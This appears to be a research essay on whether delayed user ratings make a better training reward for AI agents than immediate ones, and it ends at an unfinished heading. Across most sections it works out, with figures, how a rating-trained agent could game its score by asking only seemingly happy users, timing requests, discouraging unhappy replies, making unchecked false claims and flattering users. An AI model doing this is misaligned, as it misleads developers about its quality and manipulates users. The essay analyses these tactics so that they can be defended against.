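In *When to Ask Customers for Feedback*, Jung, Ryu and colleagues describe two randomized field experiments with more than 300,000 consumers. In the first, South Korea's largest online travel marketplace waited 1, 5, 9 or 13 days after customers' trips or activities before reminding them to post a review. For each delay, a randomly chosen control group received no reminder.

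Early reminders reduced reviews. According to *Seeking reviews from online buyers?* (2023), an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business, 6.32% of customers who received a reminder the next day posted a review within a week, compared with 12% of the control group. Reminders after five days also reduced reviews, those after nine days made no difference, and those after 13 days increased them. The researchers think early reminders annoy people who were already planning to write a review, because they feel pushed, while later reminders reach people who have forgotten. Later reminders also worked better in the second experiment, at an online clothing marketplace, where early reminders put off younger customers the most.

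The timing of the request had a negligible effect on the ratings. Only people who posted a review gave a rating, so timing could have changed the average by changing what people said or who replied. Neither effect changed the average much, unless the two cancelled out. This should reassure a developer who sends every user the same request on the same schedule. It is less reassuring about an agent that picks a different moment for each user, and the longest delay was 13 days, so the result doesn't cover a 30-day delay.

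An agent could use the drop in replies to its advantage. Suppose 60 of 100 travelers are satisfied. The assistant sends them no request, and 12% post a rating anyway. It asks the 40 dissatisfied travelers the next day, so only 6.32% of them post one. If the Korean figures apply equally to both groups, 74% of the ratings will come from satisfied travelers. To anyone who checked the logs, the assistant would appear to be promptly seeking feedback from the dissatisfied travelers.

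### Good moods and sunny days

An assistant that can read a traveler's email could wait for good news, such as a promotion, before asking for a rating. It could also ask just after it succeeds at something, such as getting a refund, or on the journey home from a trip that ended well. How much this timing would raise the rating depends on how much a person's mood affects their ratings.

The classic evidence that mood affects how satisfied people say they are comes from *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, a 1983 paper by the psychologists Schwarz and Clore. In one experiment, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event in detail before judging how satisfied they were with their lives. In the other, the researchers interviewed 84 people on sunny or rainy days. In both, people in a better mood reported more satisfaction.

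The weather result looks too large to be true. Data Colada, a blog that scrutinizes published research, points out that the effect was 1.7 points on a 10-point scale, while people who married in the past year and people who were widowed differ in life satisfaction by about 1.5 points. Later researchers looked for larger effects on unseasonably sunny or cloudy days and did not find them. They selected their days less carefully than Schwarz and Clore had, but an effect of that size should still have been visible.

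Mood can also push a rating the other way when the question is about something specific. In an experiment described in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, people who had spent time in a pleasant room rated their lives more highly than people who had been in an unpleasant one, but they rated their own housing lower, probably because it seemed worse compared with the room. Similarly, a traveler who has just had a wonderful weekend might rate last month's holiday lower.

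Leading questions, such as asking about the best dinner of the trip before requesting the rating, may also raise ratings less than expected. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, a review of how people judge their own happiness, concludes that these judgments seem "somewhat resistant to priming", meaning that what people have just been thinking about doesn't change them much. An opinion of a travel assistant is probably less settled than an opinion of one's whole life, so it might be easier to shift.

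Hotel reviews provide evidence closer to the travel case. *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews*, by Brandes and Dover, combined 12 years of bookings and reviews with weather records. On rainy days, people wrote 6.5% more reviews, and their scores were 0.1 points lower. *How rainy-day blues affect customers' evaluation behavior* also found lower ratings from people who wrote while it was raining, although the effect was weaker after a good stay. Since rain changes how many people write reviews, some of the drop could come from a different mix of reviewers rather than the same people rating more harshly. Even if mood explains the whole drop, an assistant would gain very little by waiting for good weather to ask for ratings.

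### Why weekend ratings are lower

The best evidence that timing affects who answers is *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed about 400 million reviews from 33 platforms, including Amazon, Yelp and Glassdoor. Weekend ratings were lower on 26 of the platforms and averaged 0.04 stars lower across all 33. This is surprising because people tend to be happier at weekends.

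Weekend ratings seem to be lower mostly because different people write reviews at weekends. People who reviewed only at weekends gave ratings 0.053 stars lower than people who reviewed only on weekdays. Among people who did both, weekend ratings were 0.027 stars lower, and this difference appeared on fewer platforms.

Bayerl and colleagues also ran two randomized tests of whether a company can exploit this. In one, they invited 500 people to review a restaurant, a hotel and some software on a Wednesday, and another 500 on a Saturday. The day clearly affected how many people answered, with 380 usable responses from the Wednesday group and 281 from the Saturday group. The average ratings were 4.12 and 4.07. In the other test, a software review site emailed 12,500 of its users, and ratings averaged 8.03 after the Wednesday request and 7.61 after the Saturday one. Neither difference in ratings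 was statistically significant, so the day's effect on the average rating remains unproven. The second difference comes from only 70 people, because 0.6% of those who got the email wrote a review.

Bayerl and colleagues nevertheless advise businesses to ask for reviews only on weekdays. They add that platforms could use people's reviewing histories to identify weekend reviewers and adjust whom they ask. An agent trained on ratings could learn the same strategy, and it would have much more information about each user than a review site has.

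### Asking the users who seem happy

Suppose again that 60 of 100 travelers are satisfied. The assistant asks all 60 of them for a rating but only 10 of the other 40, and everyone it asks replies honestly. It receives 70 ratings, of which 60 are favorable, so it reports 86% satisfaction when the true figure is 60%.

More generally, if s is the share of users who are satisfied, a is the share of satisfied users who end up giving a rating, and b is the same share for dissatisfied users, then

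reported satisfaction = s × a ÷ [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

The values of a and b affect reported satisfaction only through their ratio. If both fall by half, the assistant collects half as many ratings, but reported satisfaction stays the same. A developer therefore can't assume that ratings are representative just because there are many of them.

The assistant doesn't need to be certain who is satisfied. Suppose it guesses correctly for 80% of travelers in each group and asks only those it thinks are happy. It will ask 48 of the 60 satisfied travelers and 8 of the 40 dissatisfied ones, and 48 out of 56 is also 86%. Guessing this well seems feasible for an assistant that has read two weeks of messages about the trip.

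If the developer ignores unrated trips or gives them an average score, asking an unhappy traveler for a rating can only hurt the agent. Training will gradually make such requests rarer, much as Cursor's programming model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The agent has less control over who responds when a rating button is always on the screen.

### Users who have already left

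Some unhappy users stop using an assistant before anyone asks them for a rating. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues studied this at Apple in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023). They calculate that if 60% of users are satisfied, a survey of active users could find 68%.

Their formula for the error, with d for the gap between the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who come back, is approximately

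error = s × (1 − s) × d ÷ [1 − (1 − s) × d]

With s = 0.6 and d = 0.3, the error is 0.072 ÷ 0.88, or about 8 percentage points. Of every 100 users, 12 of the 40 dissatisfied ones have left, so 60 of the remaining 88 are satisfied, which is 68% rather than 60%. The formula assumes that the number of active users stays about the same, which doesn't quite fit with losing 12 in 100. This hardly matters, because holding the number exactly constant gives 67%.

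The value of d matters much more, and Xiu and colleagues chose 0.3 only as an illustration. They also measured the actual gap among about 14,000 users of a smartphone assistant. Human reviewers judged whether one reply to each user was helpful, and the researchers compared how soon similar users returned after helpful and unhelpful replies. The gap was largest after about 24 hours, when the share of users who had returned was 3.2 percentage points lower after an unhelpful reply. It was no longer significant after about a week. With d = 0.032, a true rate of 60% would appear as 61%.

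That measurement probably understates the problem for a travel assistant, because a ruined holiday could more easily make someone delete the app than one unhelpful answer about the weather. Repeated failures may also drive away more people than a single one. Among new users in the same study, those who soon quit had made more unusual or complicated requests than those who stayed, and the assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail at such requests. The gap for a bad trip is unknown, so 68% is best read as an example of what could happen.

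If d were 0.3, departures and selective requests would add up as follows for the 100 travelers:

| Who gives a rating | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Reported satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Everyone who still uses the assistant | 60 | 28 | 68% |
| All satisfied travelers and a quarter of the others | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| The same selection, among those who still use the assistant | 60 | 7 | 90% |

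Users leaving is a bigger problem when the rating request is delayed, because they have 30 days to leave before it arrives, while an immediate request reaches them during the conversation. Xiu and colleagues recommend sampling from all users where possible, not just those who were active in a particular period. For a travel assistant, that would mean also emailing people who had closed their accounts, if they had agreed to be contacted.

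### What US law says about review gating

Companies asked selectively for reviews long before AI agents existed. In a practice called review gating, a business first asks customers privately what they thought, then invites only the happy ones to post a public review. Marketing advice often includes the false claim that a 2024 US rule bans this practice.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued that rule on consumer reviews, which took effect on October 21, 2024. Among other things, it prohibits buying or selling fake reviews, paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and some ways of suppressing bad reviews. Courts can impose civil penalties on businesses that knowingly break it. FTC staff say the rule doesn't specifically prohibit businesses from requesting reviews only from customers they think are happy, but that doing so could still violate the FTC Act,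 the broader law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The staff also say their answers aren't definitive and don't protect businesses from liability.

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) give an example of when gating could break that broader law. A marketer asks recent buyers for feedback, invites only those who are very positive to post reviews on other websites, and thanks the rest. This may be unfair or deceptive if it makes the posted reviews substantially more positive than they would otherwise have been. Inviting all recent buyers to post reviews would not be unfair or deceptive, even if the marketer said it hoped for positive ones.

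These rules protect shoppers who read reviews, so they may not cover ratings that a company uses only to train an agent. FTC staff define a consumer review as one that someone posts on a website or platform for such reviews. A private score that a traveler gives an assistant doesn't fit this definition. If the company advertised its assistant as having "90% satisfied travelers", the claim could mislead consumers, and the general law against deception would become relevant. But a developer that privately trains on a biased average mainly misleads itself, and it can't rely on regulators to find the problem.

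### Taking the request away from the agent

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the agent decide whom to ask, when to ask and how to word the question. A separate team at the company or an outside survey firm could draw a random sample from everyone the agent has helped, including people who no longer use it, and send everyone sampled the same plain question.

If every rating request arrives on day 30, the ratings are easy to compare, but the agent can learn to send a cheerful reminder on day 29. If the survey team instead picks a random day between 20 and 40 for each traveler and hides it from the agent, the agent can't time its messages so precisely. But some travelers will then answer from fresher memories than others, so the team would need to record each delay and compare ratings given after similar delays.

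Some travelers may not reply even if the team selects them at random, so it should also report how many didn't. Suppose it asks 100 travelers, 80 reply, and 50 of those are satisfied. The reported rate is 62.5%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 50%, if the 20 who didn't reply were all dissatisfied, to 70%, if they were all satisfied. If only 10 reply and 6 are satisfied, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, because the team doesn't know whether the other 90 were satisfied.

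A small sample with a high response rate is therefore more useful than a huge one with a low rate. At the software site's response rate of 0.6%, these limits would be useless. By contrast, Bayerl and colleagues recruited people for their other experiment through a research platform and told them to expect a second part, and more than half of those invited gave usable answers on either day. A company could recruit a few thousand travelers before their trips and pay them to answer later, whatever they thought of the assistant.

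The developer also has to decide how unanswered surveys should count toward the agent's reward. Ignoring them rewards the agent for discouraging unhappy travelers from replying, for instance by telling them that the survey is optional and long. Counting them as the lowest score would reward it for pestering everyone to reply. The safest choice may be to keep the agent from discussing the survey at all, and to check its messages for any mention of it.

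Even a small random survey would let a developer measure how much the agent's requests distort its score. Suppose the ratings the assistant requested averaged 4.4 stars, while a random survey of similar travelers, nearly all of whom replied, averaged 3.9. Most of the half-star gap would come from the assistant's choices about whom to ask, when and how. Messages the assistant sent before the request would still affect the survey ratings, because the surveyed travelers would have read them too.

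## Whether delayed ratings are harder or easier to game than immediate ones

If the agent no longer controls the rating request, defenders and critics of delayed ratings disagree mainly about what happens before the request arrives. Defenders expect users to correct their judgments after seeing the outcome, while critics expect the agent to weaken that correction. Both can happen to the same user, so whether delayed ratings are harder to game depends on which affects the score more.

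Suppose a false claim adds g stars to the rating of a user who never finds out, and takes c stars off the rating of a user who does. If d is the share of users who have found out by the time they rate, the claim raises the average score when

(1 − d) × g > d × c, or d < g ÷ (g + c)

Suppose a false claim adds 0.5 stars (g) to the ratings of users who haven't found out and takes 2 stars (c) from the ratings of those who have. The claim then raises the average rating if fewer than 20% of users have found out. Almost nobody has at the end of a conversation, so an immediate rating rewards the claim. Delaying the rating helps only if it increases the share of users who find out (d). The agent can keep that share low by discouraging users from checking, or reduce the penalty with a good excuse. An excuse that cut the penalty to 1 star would raise the threshold to 33%.

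### Approval and regret among Claude users

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with the AI assistant Claude. They looked for potentially disempowering exchanges, meaning ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values. For example, a user might ask whether their partner is manipulative and get a confident yes, or ask for a breakup message and send it word for word. To protect privacy, language models graded the conversations. More than 95% of the grades were within one step of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-step scale.

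Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed two of the researchers, puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The evidence on ratings comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users pressed thumbs up or thumbs down.

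Potentially disempowering conversations got more thumbs-up than average, whether they involved beliefs, value judgments or actions. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when they seemed to have acted on Claude's words, or accepted its judgments, in ways that didn't fit their own values. Many of these users expressed regret.

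This pattern suggests that consequences correct a rating only when the user can see them. Someone who sends an AI-written message to an ex-partner and gets blocked knows within hours that it went badly, but someone who comes to believe that an intelligence agency is watching them may never see clear proof that they are wrong. Some users with false beliefs suffered consequences, including lost money and damaged relationships, yet most went on believing. So for consequences to correct a rating, users have to notice that something has gone wrong and also connect it with what the AI told them.

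However, the result partly follows from how the categories are defined. The language models often identified harmful actions from expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The models identified false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. The comparison therefore fits the idea that visible consequences correct ratings, but it doesn't show how large the correction is.

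The ratings have other limits. Each applies to a whole conversation, so a positive rating might reflect approval of parts other than the advice. Users chose whether to rate, probably more often after very good or very bad experiences, and nobody controlled the delay. Users who regretted an action were counted only if they returned to the same conversation and mentioned it, which many who regret following advice presumably never do. Comparing ratings of the same advice before and after its consequences would be much better evidence.

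Above-average approval also doesn't prove that training will make such conversations more common. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies the reward during training. They used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude write up to 32 answers to each, and picked the ones the preference model scored highest. This barely changed how common disempowering answers were. The preference model had been trained to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset users' preferences, but selecting answers by its scores didn't reliably reduce disempowerment.

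### How much a visible outcome can change a rating

The shopping study by Liang and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much learning the outcome corrects ratings. Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. Afterwards, the less misleading chatbot averaged 3.71 out of 5 and the more misleading one 2.65, a gap of 1.06 points. The standard deviations were 1.10 and 1.55, or about 1.34 pooled, so the gap was about 0.8 standard deviations. With 100 people per chatbot, the true gap could plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.4 points.

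Seeing the outcome can correct ratings by an average of 1.06 points when the agent doesn't interfere. The correction was probably larger for customers who bought an unsuitable product, because the average also includes people who bought nothing and so learned nothing new. If customers had given their ratings after a month rather than a few minutes, some of the buyers' annoyance might have faded, or it might have grown each time they used the product.

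### Could an agent close the gap?

The table shows four kinds of influence on how people judge an experience or an idea. It converts each effect into stars by multiplying it by 1.34, the spread from the shopping study.

| Influence | What the researchers measured | Standard deviations | Equivalent in stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot | Support for a basic income | 0.034 | 0.05 |
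| A gentler end to a colonoscopy | Remembered discomfort | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| An excellent recovery from a service failure | Satisfaction | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| One openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot | Support for a basic income | 0.36 | 0.5 |

None of these comes close to 1.06 stars. The three largest together would roughly cover the gap, but only if each had its full effect on the same user and the effects added up. That seems unlikely when the customer has just bought a television with the wrong resolution.

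The conversion is very rough. A standard deviation describes how much people differed in one study, and travelers rating an assistant may differ more or less. Support for a basic income also differs from satisfaction with a purchase. Memory experiments are even harder to convert because they count recalled words or wrongly attributed features. For example, if an agent shifted a traveler's memory by 0.35 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of memory changed the rating by only 0.3 standard deviations, the rating would change by about 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.14 stars.

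Real agents could also be more effective than these studies suggest, because training would select the messages that worked best. Familiarity might matter more than any single message. Over the five sessions of the Google DeepMind study, ratings of a chatbot's usefulness and competence rose by about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. But an honest assistant would benefit from familiarity too, so familiarity wouldn't necessarily help a misleading one catch up.

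An agent could close most of the gap without changing anyone's opinion by choosing which customers to ask for ratings. Suppose half of the misleading chatbot's customers would give it 4 stars and half would give it 1.3, for an average of 2.65. If the agent can guess which group a customer belongs to 80% of the time and asks only those it thinks are satisfied, four-fifths of its ratings will be 4s. Its average rises to 3.46, which closes about three-quarters of the gap. A developer who lets the agent handle its own rating requests could therefore lose most of the benefit of delaying ratings.

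An agent that can't close the gap still has a reason to game the rating. It can describe the television honestly, avoid the one-star penalty, and then send cheerful messages that add 0.1 stars. Delayed ratings would discourage the lie but reward the messages. The 1.06-star gap is therefore much better evidence of how well delayed ratings punish false claims about visible outcomes than of how well they resist other kinds of influence.

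### A laptop that lacks a feature

Immediate ratings are easier to game than delayed ones when users can easily tell how things turned out. Suppose an assistant claims that a laptop can run two external monitors when it can run only one. If each buyer has a 5% chance each day of trying a second monitor, 23% will have found out after five days and 79% after 30. With the invented values above, the false claim raises the score if the rating is collected within about four days and lowers it if the rating is collected later.

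An agent that stayed in contact could try to blame the cable or persuade the buyer that one monitor is better for concentration. Either might work on a few people, but the buyer can try another cable, and the argument about concentration doesn't give them what they paid for. A complaint to the shop would probably settle the matter.

Buyers can go months without checking a feature, even when checking is easy. If they had only a 0.5% chance each day of trying a second monitor, just 14% would discover within 30 days that the claim about it was false, and making the claim would still increase the agent's reward. Developers choosing a rating delay would therefore need to know how soon buyers use the features they care about, not just the type of product.

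### A trip or a course of advice

The shopping study provides little evidence about outcomes that are open to interpretation. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and online courses, and again found that immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility. But in those tests too, the customer wanted listed features, such as a gluten-free menu, that each option either had or lacked. Few of the things that make a holiday good can be checked that way.

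Immediate and delayed ratings of a trip are vulnerable to different tricks. An immediate rating rewards overselling. A delayed one makes overselling riskier, but the agent may benefit from a strong ending, selective reminders or a favorable account of what went wrong. Suppose one trip deserves 0.4 stars more than another. An agent that can add half a star through this kind of influence could make the worse trip score higher, though the same influence couldn't hide a missing feature on a laptop.

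In the largest relevant trial, delaying the ratings does not seem to have made AI advice look better than it was. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, those who had received personal advice were no more likely than the hobby group to say that following the chatbot's advice had made them feel better. Their well-being was no better either, so on average the delayed answers agreed with the other measures.

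But people who said they had followed the advice rated its value about 1 point higher out of 5 than those who hadn't, and the difference was just as large in the hobby group. This difference is nearly as big as the gap between the two shopping chatbots. Taking any advice might make people feel better, or people who were already motivated to change might both follow more advice and rate it more highly. Luettgau and colleagues warn that they can't tell which, because they didn't assign people to follow the advice. If following advice itself raises ratings, an agent could learn to give easy suggestions that users are likely to follow, even when harder ones would help more.

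The participants had only one conversation with the chatbot, so it couldn't influence them in the weeks before they answered. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested repeated contact by randomly assigning 1,364 Americans either to use no chatbot or to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. People consistently found the agreeable chatbot more helpful than the neutral one. Yet by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

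Participants in this trial would have had trouble noticing that downside, because each had used only one of the chatbots and a slightly less satisfying talk with a friend could have many causes. The agreeable chatbot still had an advantage after three weeks. However, people rated each conversation right after having it, and nobody asked them to look back on earlier advice. The trial therefore shows that immediate ratings can stay high while a hidden downside develops, but a well-worded delayed question might have detected it.

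Some short-term appeal does wear off. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared, over a month, chatbots that tried to build a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided it. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points more, but the benefit shrank with each session and didn't lead to better psychological health. Delayed ratings might therefore reward charm less, unless the agent can renew the good mood just before the user answers.

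For trips and personal advice, a delayed rating is probably harder to game than an immediate one if the agent has no contact with the user during the delay and no control over the rating request. If the agent has both, the delayed rating may well be easier to game. Nobody has tested this directly, and the answer could differ between a traveler with a clear complaint and one who just found the trip a bit dull.

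### A false belief that nobody tests

Delaying the rating helps least when the user never learns the truth. Suppose an assistant wrongly convinces a traveler that a cheaper hotel was unsafe, and the traveler never looks into it. If 2% of such travelers eventually find out, then under the same invented values the false claim still adds 0.45 stars to the average rating after a month. The delayed rating is therefore about as easy to game as the immediate one.

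Delay may even make ratings easier to game if the agent keeps talking to the user. In most of the patterns Sharma and colleagues identified in conversations with a potential for false beliefs, the problem grew as the conversation went on. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it, and built further claims on it. An assistant that talks to the traveler for another month could similarly keep confirming that the cheaper hotel was unsafe, and the traveler might become more grateful for the warning each time.

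Delaying the rating does give other people a chance to correct a false belief, as a colleague did with the outdated workplace policy in the browser-extension trial. But this only happens if the belief comes up in front of someone who knows better. People often discuss workplace rules with colleagues, but few travelers discuss the safety of a hotel they didn't book.

### Noise, missing ratings and bad luck

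Delayed ratings also make it harder to tell whether an agent has improved. As a rule of thumb, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions of an agent, a developer needs about this many ratings for each:

ratings needed = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

In the shopping study, the combined standard deviation was about 1.0 for immediate ratings and 1.34 for ratings given after the outcome. Some of the extra variation is useful because it reflects whether people got what they needed, but it also makes small improvements harder to detect. To detect an improvement of 0.1 stars, a developer would need about 1,600 immediate ratings per version, or about 2,900 later ones. Detecting the gap of 1.06 stars would take only 26 later ratings per version.

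Many users will also never give a second rating. Gebreegziabher and colleagues recorded 182 conversations but got both ratings for only 71 (39%). At that rate, 2,900 delayed ratings would require about 7,400 users. Some users declined, but the extension also asked for a second rating only when it found an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation. Such a match doesn't prove that the user had acted on the advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 95% of participants returned for the second part, so a developer who recruits people for a study can lose far fewer. Immediate ratings are incomplete too, since most people ignore the thumbs buttons.

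Asking users to rate an AI repeatedly can change how they judge it. One participant in the browser-extension trial said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how often chatbots affirm whatever users tell them. That awareness may have made her later ratings more accurate, but it may also make people in such a study harder to flatter than ordinary users. An agent that performs well with them could still learn to flatter other users.

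A delayed rating also reflects events the agent did not cause, such as storms. Over many trips, this luck should even out between two versions of an assistant, but only if the developer assigns travelers to the versions at random. If one version served more people in the stormy season, it would look worse even if it were just as good. Random assignment would not remove the contact effect, however, because the versions also differ in their influence over users.

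## When changing a user's view of the past is manipulation

A traveler spends five days of a two-week trip hiking through mountains in heavy rain. On the third day they would have given the trip 2 out of 10. A month later they are proud of having finished, tell friends about the leaking tent, and give the trip a 9. People who hold the third position on delayed ratings think the 9 can be right, even if the traveler has learned no new facts and a conversation with the assistant prompted the change.

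Their strongest argument is that the 2 isn't necessarily truer than a later score. Somebody who is cold and exhausted thinks mostly about that, and can't yet know what the walk will mean to them. Other people often help them work that out. A friend might ask what kept the traveler going, and the answer might be something true that the traveler hadn't noticed. Few people would call that tampering with a memory. People can also come to regret a year they enjoyed at the time. A developer who treated every later change of mind as an error would be overruling users about their own lives.

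This argument covers what events mean to someone, but not what happened. Sharma and colleagues separate the two in their study of Claude users. In their example, a person may know all the facts about a forest and still, under pressure they don't notice, adopt someone else's view of whether it's worth protecting. The researchers don't count every change in behavior or every case of deferring to an AI as harmful. But they think people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that makes that judgment for a user can disempower them, even with good intentions. A traveler who remembers exactly how wet the walk was could likewise adopt the assistant's opinion of it.

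### The experiencing self and the remembering self

Daniel Kahneman, who ran many of the peak-end experiments, described a conflict between two selves in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The experiencing self lives through each moment, while the remembering self keeps the story, answers questions about how things went and decides what to do next. Kahneman asked readers to imagine that after a vacation they would lose all their photos and take a drug that erased their memories of the trip. Someone who would then cancel a mountain walk but still spend a week at the beach wants the walk mainly for the remembering self.

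The case for the experiencing self is that it does all the suffering and enjoying. A person in pain suffers even if a drug later erases the memory. The remembering self also judges the amount of pain poorly, since it largely ignores how long an experience lasted.

One argument for the remembering self is that people seem to want a good story as well as good moments. Another is that memories last, but this is weaker than it looks because people may spend little time revisiting them. In a 2010 talk, Kahneman estimated that he had spent about 25 minutes in four years thinking about a three-week trip to Antarctica, the best vacation he had ever had. The trip itself lasted 336 waking hours, at 16 a day. If memories mattered only for the pleasure of revisiting them, they would matter very little. Defending the remembering self therefore requires another reason, such as that memories make up much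 of people's sense of who they are. On that view, pride in the mountain walk can matter even on days when the traveler never thinks about it.

Kahneman concluded that a theory of well-being has to consider both the experiencing self and the remembering self. That seems right, but it supports the third position less than its supporters might hope. A delayed rating comes from the remembering self, so training on it takes the experiencing self into account only where memory reflects the experience fairly. The accuracy of memories also matters if a remembered life matters, because people who care about having had a good trip usually want the trip to have actually been good.

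### What therapists do with the past

Cognitive reappraisal means changing how you interpret an event to change how you feel about it. In cognitive therapy, a client might write down a painful thought, such as "I ruined the holiday by missing the flight". They list the evidence for and against it, look for a fairer interpretation, and check how strongly they still believe the original thought. The therapist mostly asks questions. The client still knows they missed the flight but draws a different conclusion from it.

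There is good evidence that reappraisal helps. In 2012, Webb, Miles and Sheeran combined 306 experimental comparisons of ways to regulate emotion. Reinterpreting the situation improved emotional outcomes by 0.36 standard deviations, and taking an outside perspective improved them by 0.45. Many of these were short laboratory experiments. For longer-lasting problems, Cuijpers and colleagues reviewed 409 trials of cognitive behavior therapy for depression in 2023 and found an advantage of 0.79 standard deviations over control conditions. That therapy includes much more than reappraisal, so the advantage can't all be attributed to reappraisal.

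Reappraisal may also do harm when the person could still fix the problem. Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013) studied 170 people who had recently been through stressful events. Those who were better at reappraisal had fewer symptoms of depression if the stress was beyond their control, but more if they could have done something about it. The study was correlational and didn't involve rating AI agents, but the distinction fits the travel case well. The traveler can't change a finished trip, so making peace with it does little harm. But they can still claim a refund or stop using the assistant, and a soothing message might make them less likely to do either.

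### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, but disagree about what it is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews the main proposals.

Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses or distorts a person's reasoning. Joseph Raz wrote that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Eric Cave describes one variety that works through motives the person isn't conscious of. It is hard to say exactly which influences should count. Counting every non-rational influence would make it manipulative to dress up for a job interview. But if an influence has to skip reasoning altogether, almost nothing qualifies except subliminal advertising, and even that would qualify only if it worked as well as people imagine.

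Others focus on whether the influence is hidden. Alan Ware proposed in 1981 that the target of manipulation doesn't know or understand how someone is influencing them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum add that the target couldn't easily find out. These accounts cover misdirection and many uses of cognitive biases, but not nagging or guilt trips, which people notice. In Radim Belohrad's version, the manipulator hides the motive but not necessarily the influence.

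Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, an attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Claudia Mills similarly describes a manipulator who knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones, and Anne Barnhill adds that the result is typically not in the target's interest. Because Noggle includes attention, his account can cover a misleading reminder in which every word is true. It fits charm and peer pressure less well, since they needn't involve a trick. *Interpersonal Manipulation* concedes that trickery explains many standard cases but rejects it as a general account.

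Finally, manipulation may mean influencing someone without caring whether they end up with good reasons. Moti Gorin defines it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if it works through the target's own reasoning. Michael Klenk doesn't require a deliberate failure. In his view, manipulators choose whatever works, without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons.

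The difference between Gorin's and Klenk's definitions matters for AI agents because training can produce an influential message that nobody intended. Noggle, Mills and Gorin all define manipulation by what someone is trying to do, so such a message might not count as manipulation on their definitions. Klenk's definition fits a trained agent closely, because training on ratings reinforces messages that raise the score whether or not they give users good reasons to give a higher rating.

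### Prolonging an examination to improve the memory

Medicine offers a test case in which the aim is plainly good. In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (2025), Richard Armitage asks whether doctors may lengthen an uncomfortable examination so that it ends more mildly, as in the colonoscopy trial. The milder ending is meant to leave patients with a better memory of the examination and make them more willing to return.

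There are several arguments for adding the extra minutes. Repeat examinations can catch cancer early, when treatment works better and costs less. Patients who remember one procedure favorably might agree to others, though nobody has tested that. The extra minutes use few resources, and the groups that now attend least would have the most to gain. Armitage therefore thinks the practice satisfies two standard principles of medical ethics, which require doctors to benefit patients and to distribute benefits and burdens fairly.

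The main objection is that patients don't know that minutes of discomfort are being added. Doctors needn't explain everything, and they routinely tell people not to eat before surgery without saying why. But Armitage argues that doctors owe more explanation the more a decision is likely to matter to the patient, and most people would care about extra discomfort with no immediate medical purpose. Adding the minutes also isn't a nudge, a gentle push that leaves people free to choose otherwise, because patients can't refuse something they don't know is optional.

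Doctors sometimes defend harmful side effects with the doctrine of double effect. It allows an act with a good and a bad effect if the act isn't wrong in itself, the doctor doesn't intend the harm even as a means, the good is impossible without the harm, and the harm isn't out of proportion to the good. The longer examination fails two of these conditions, because the mild discomfort at the end is the means of improving the memory and there are other ways to bring patients back. Proportion is also hard to judge without asking patients how bad the extra minutes are. If the five-percentage-point rise in return visits in the colonoscopy trial was real, about 20 patients would have to go through the longer ending for each additional one who came back.

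Consent would remove most of these objections, but Armitage worries that it might also remove the benefit, much as a placebo may stop working when patients know what it is. No one has tested this for the longer ending. The cold-water experiment gives some reason for optimism, since most of the students preferred the longer trial even though, on average, they knew it had lasted longer. But they didn't know why the researchers had lengthened it. Asking patients beforehand whether they'd like a slower, gentler finish seems sensible, and it would show whether the benefit depends on keeping patients from understanding the practice.

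The four accounts also disagree about this case. On Ware's view it is manipulation, because patients don't understand how the doctor is influencing them. Noggle's view gives a less certain answer, because the ending really was milder and patients needn't believe anything false about it, though they may give it too much weight. On Klenk's view, the answer would depend on whether the doctor cared about patients' reasons for returning. The good reason to have another colonoscopy is that it can find cancer, and a pleasant memory of the last one doesn't make that reason stronger.

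### Four messages about one trip

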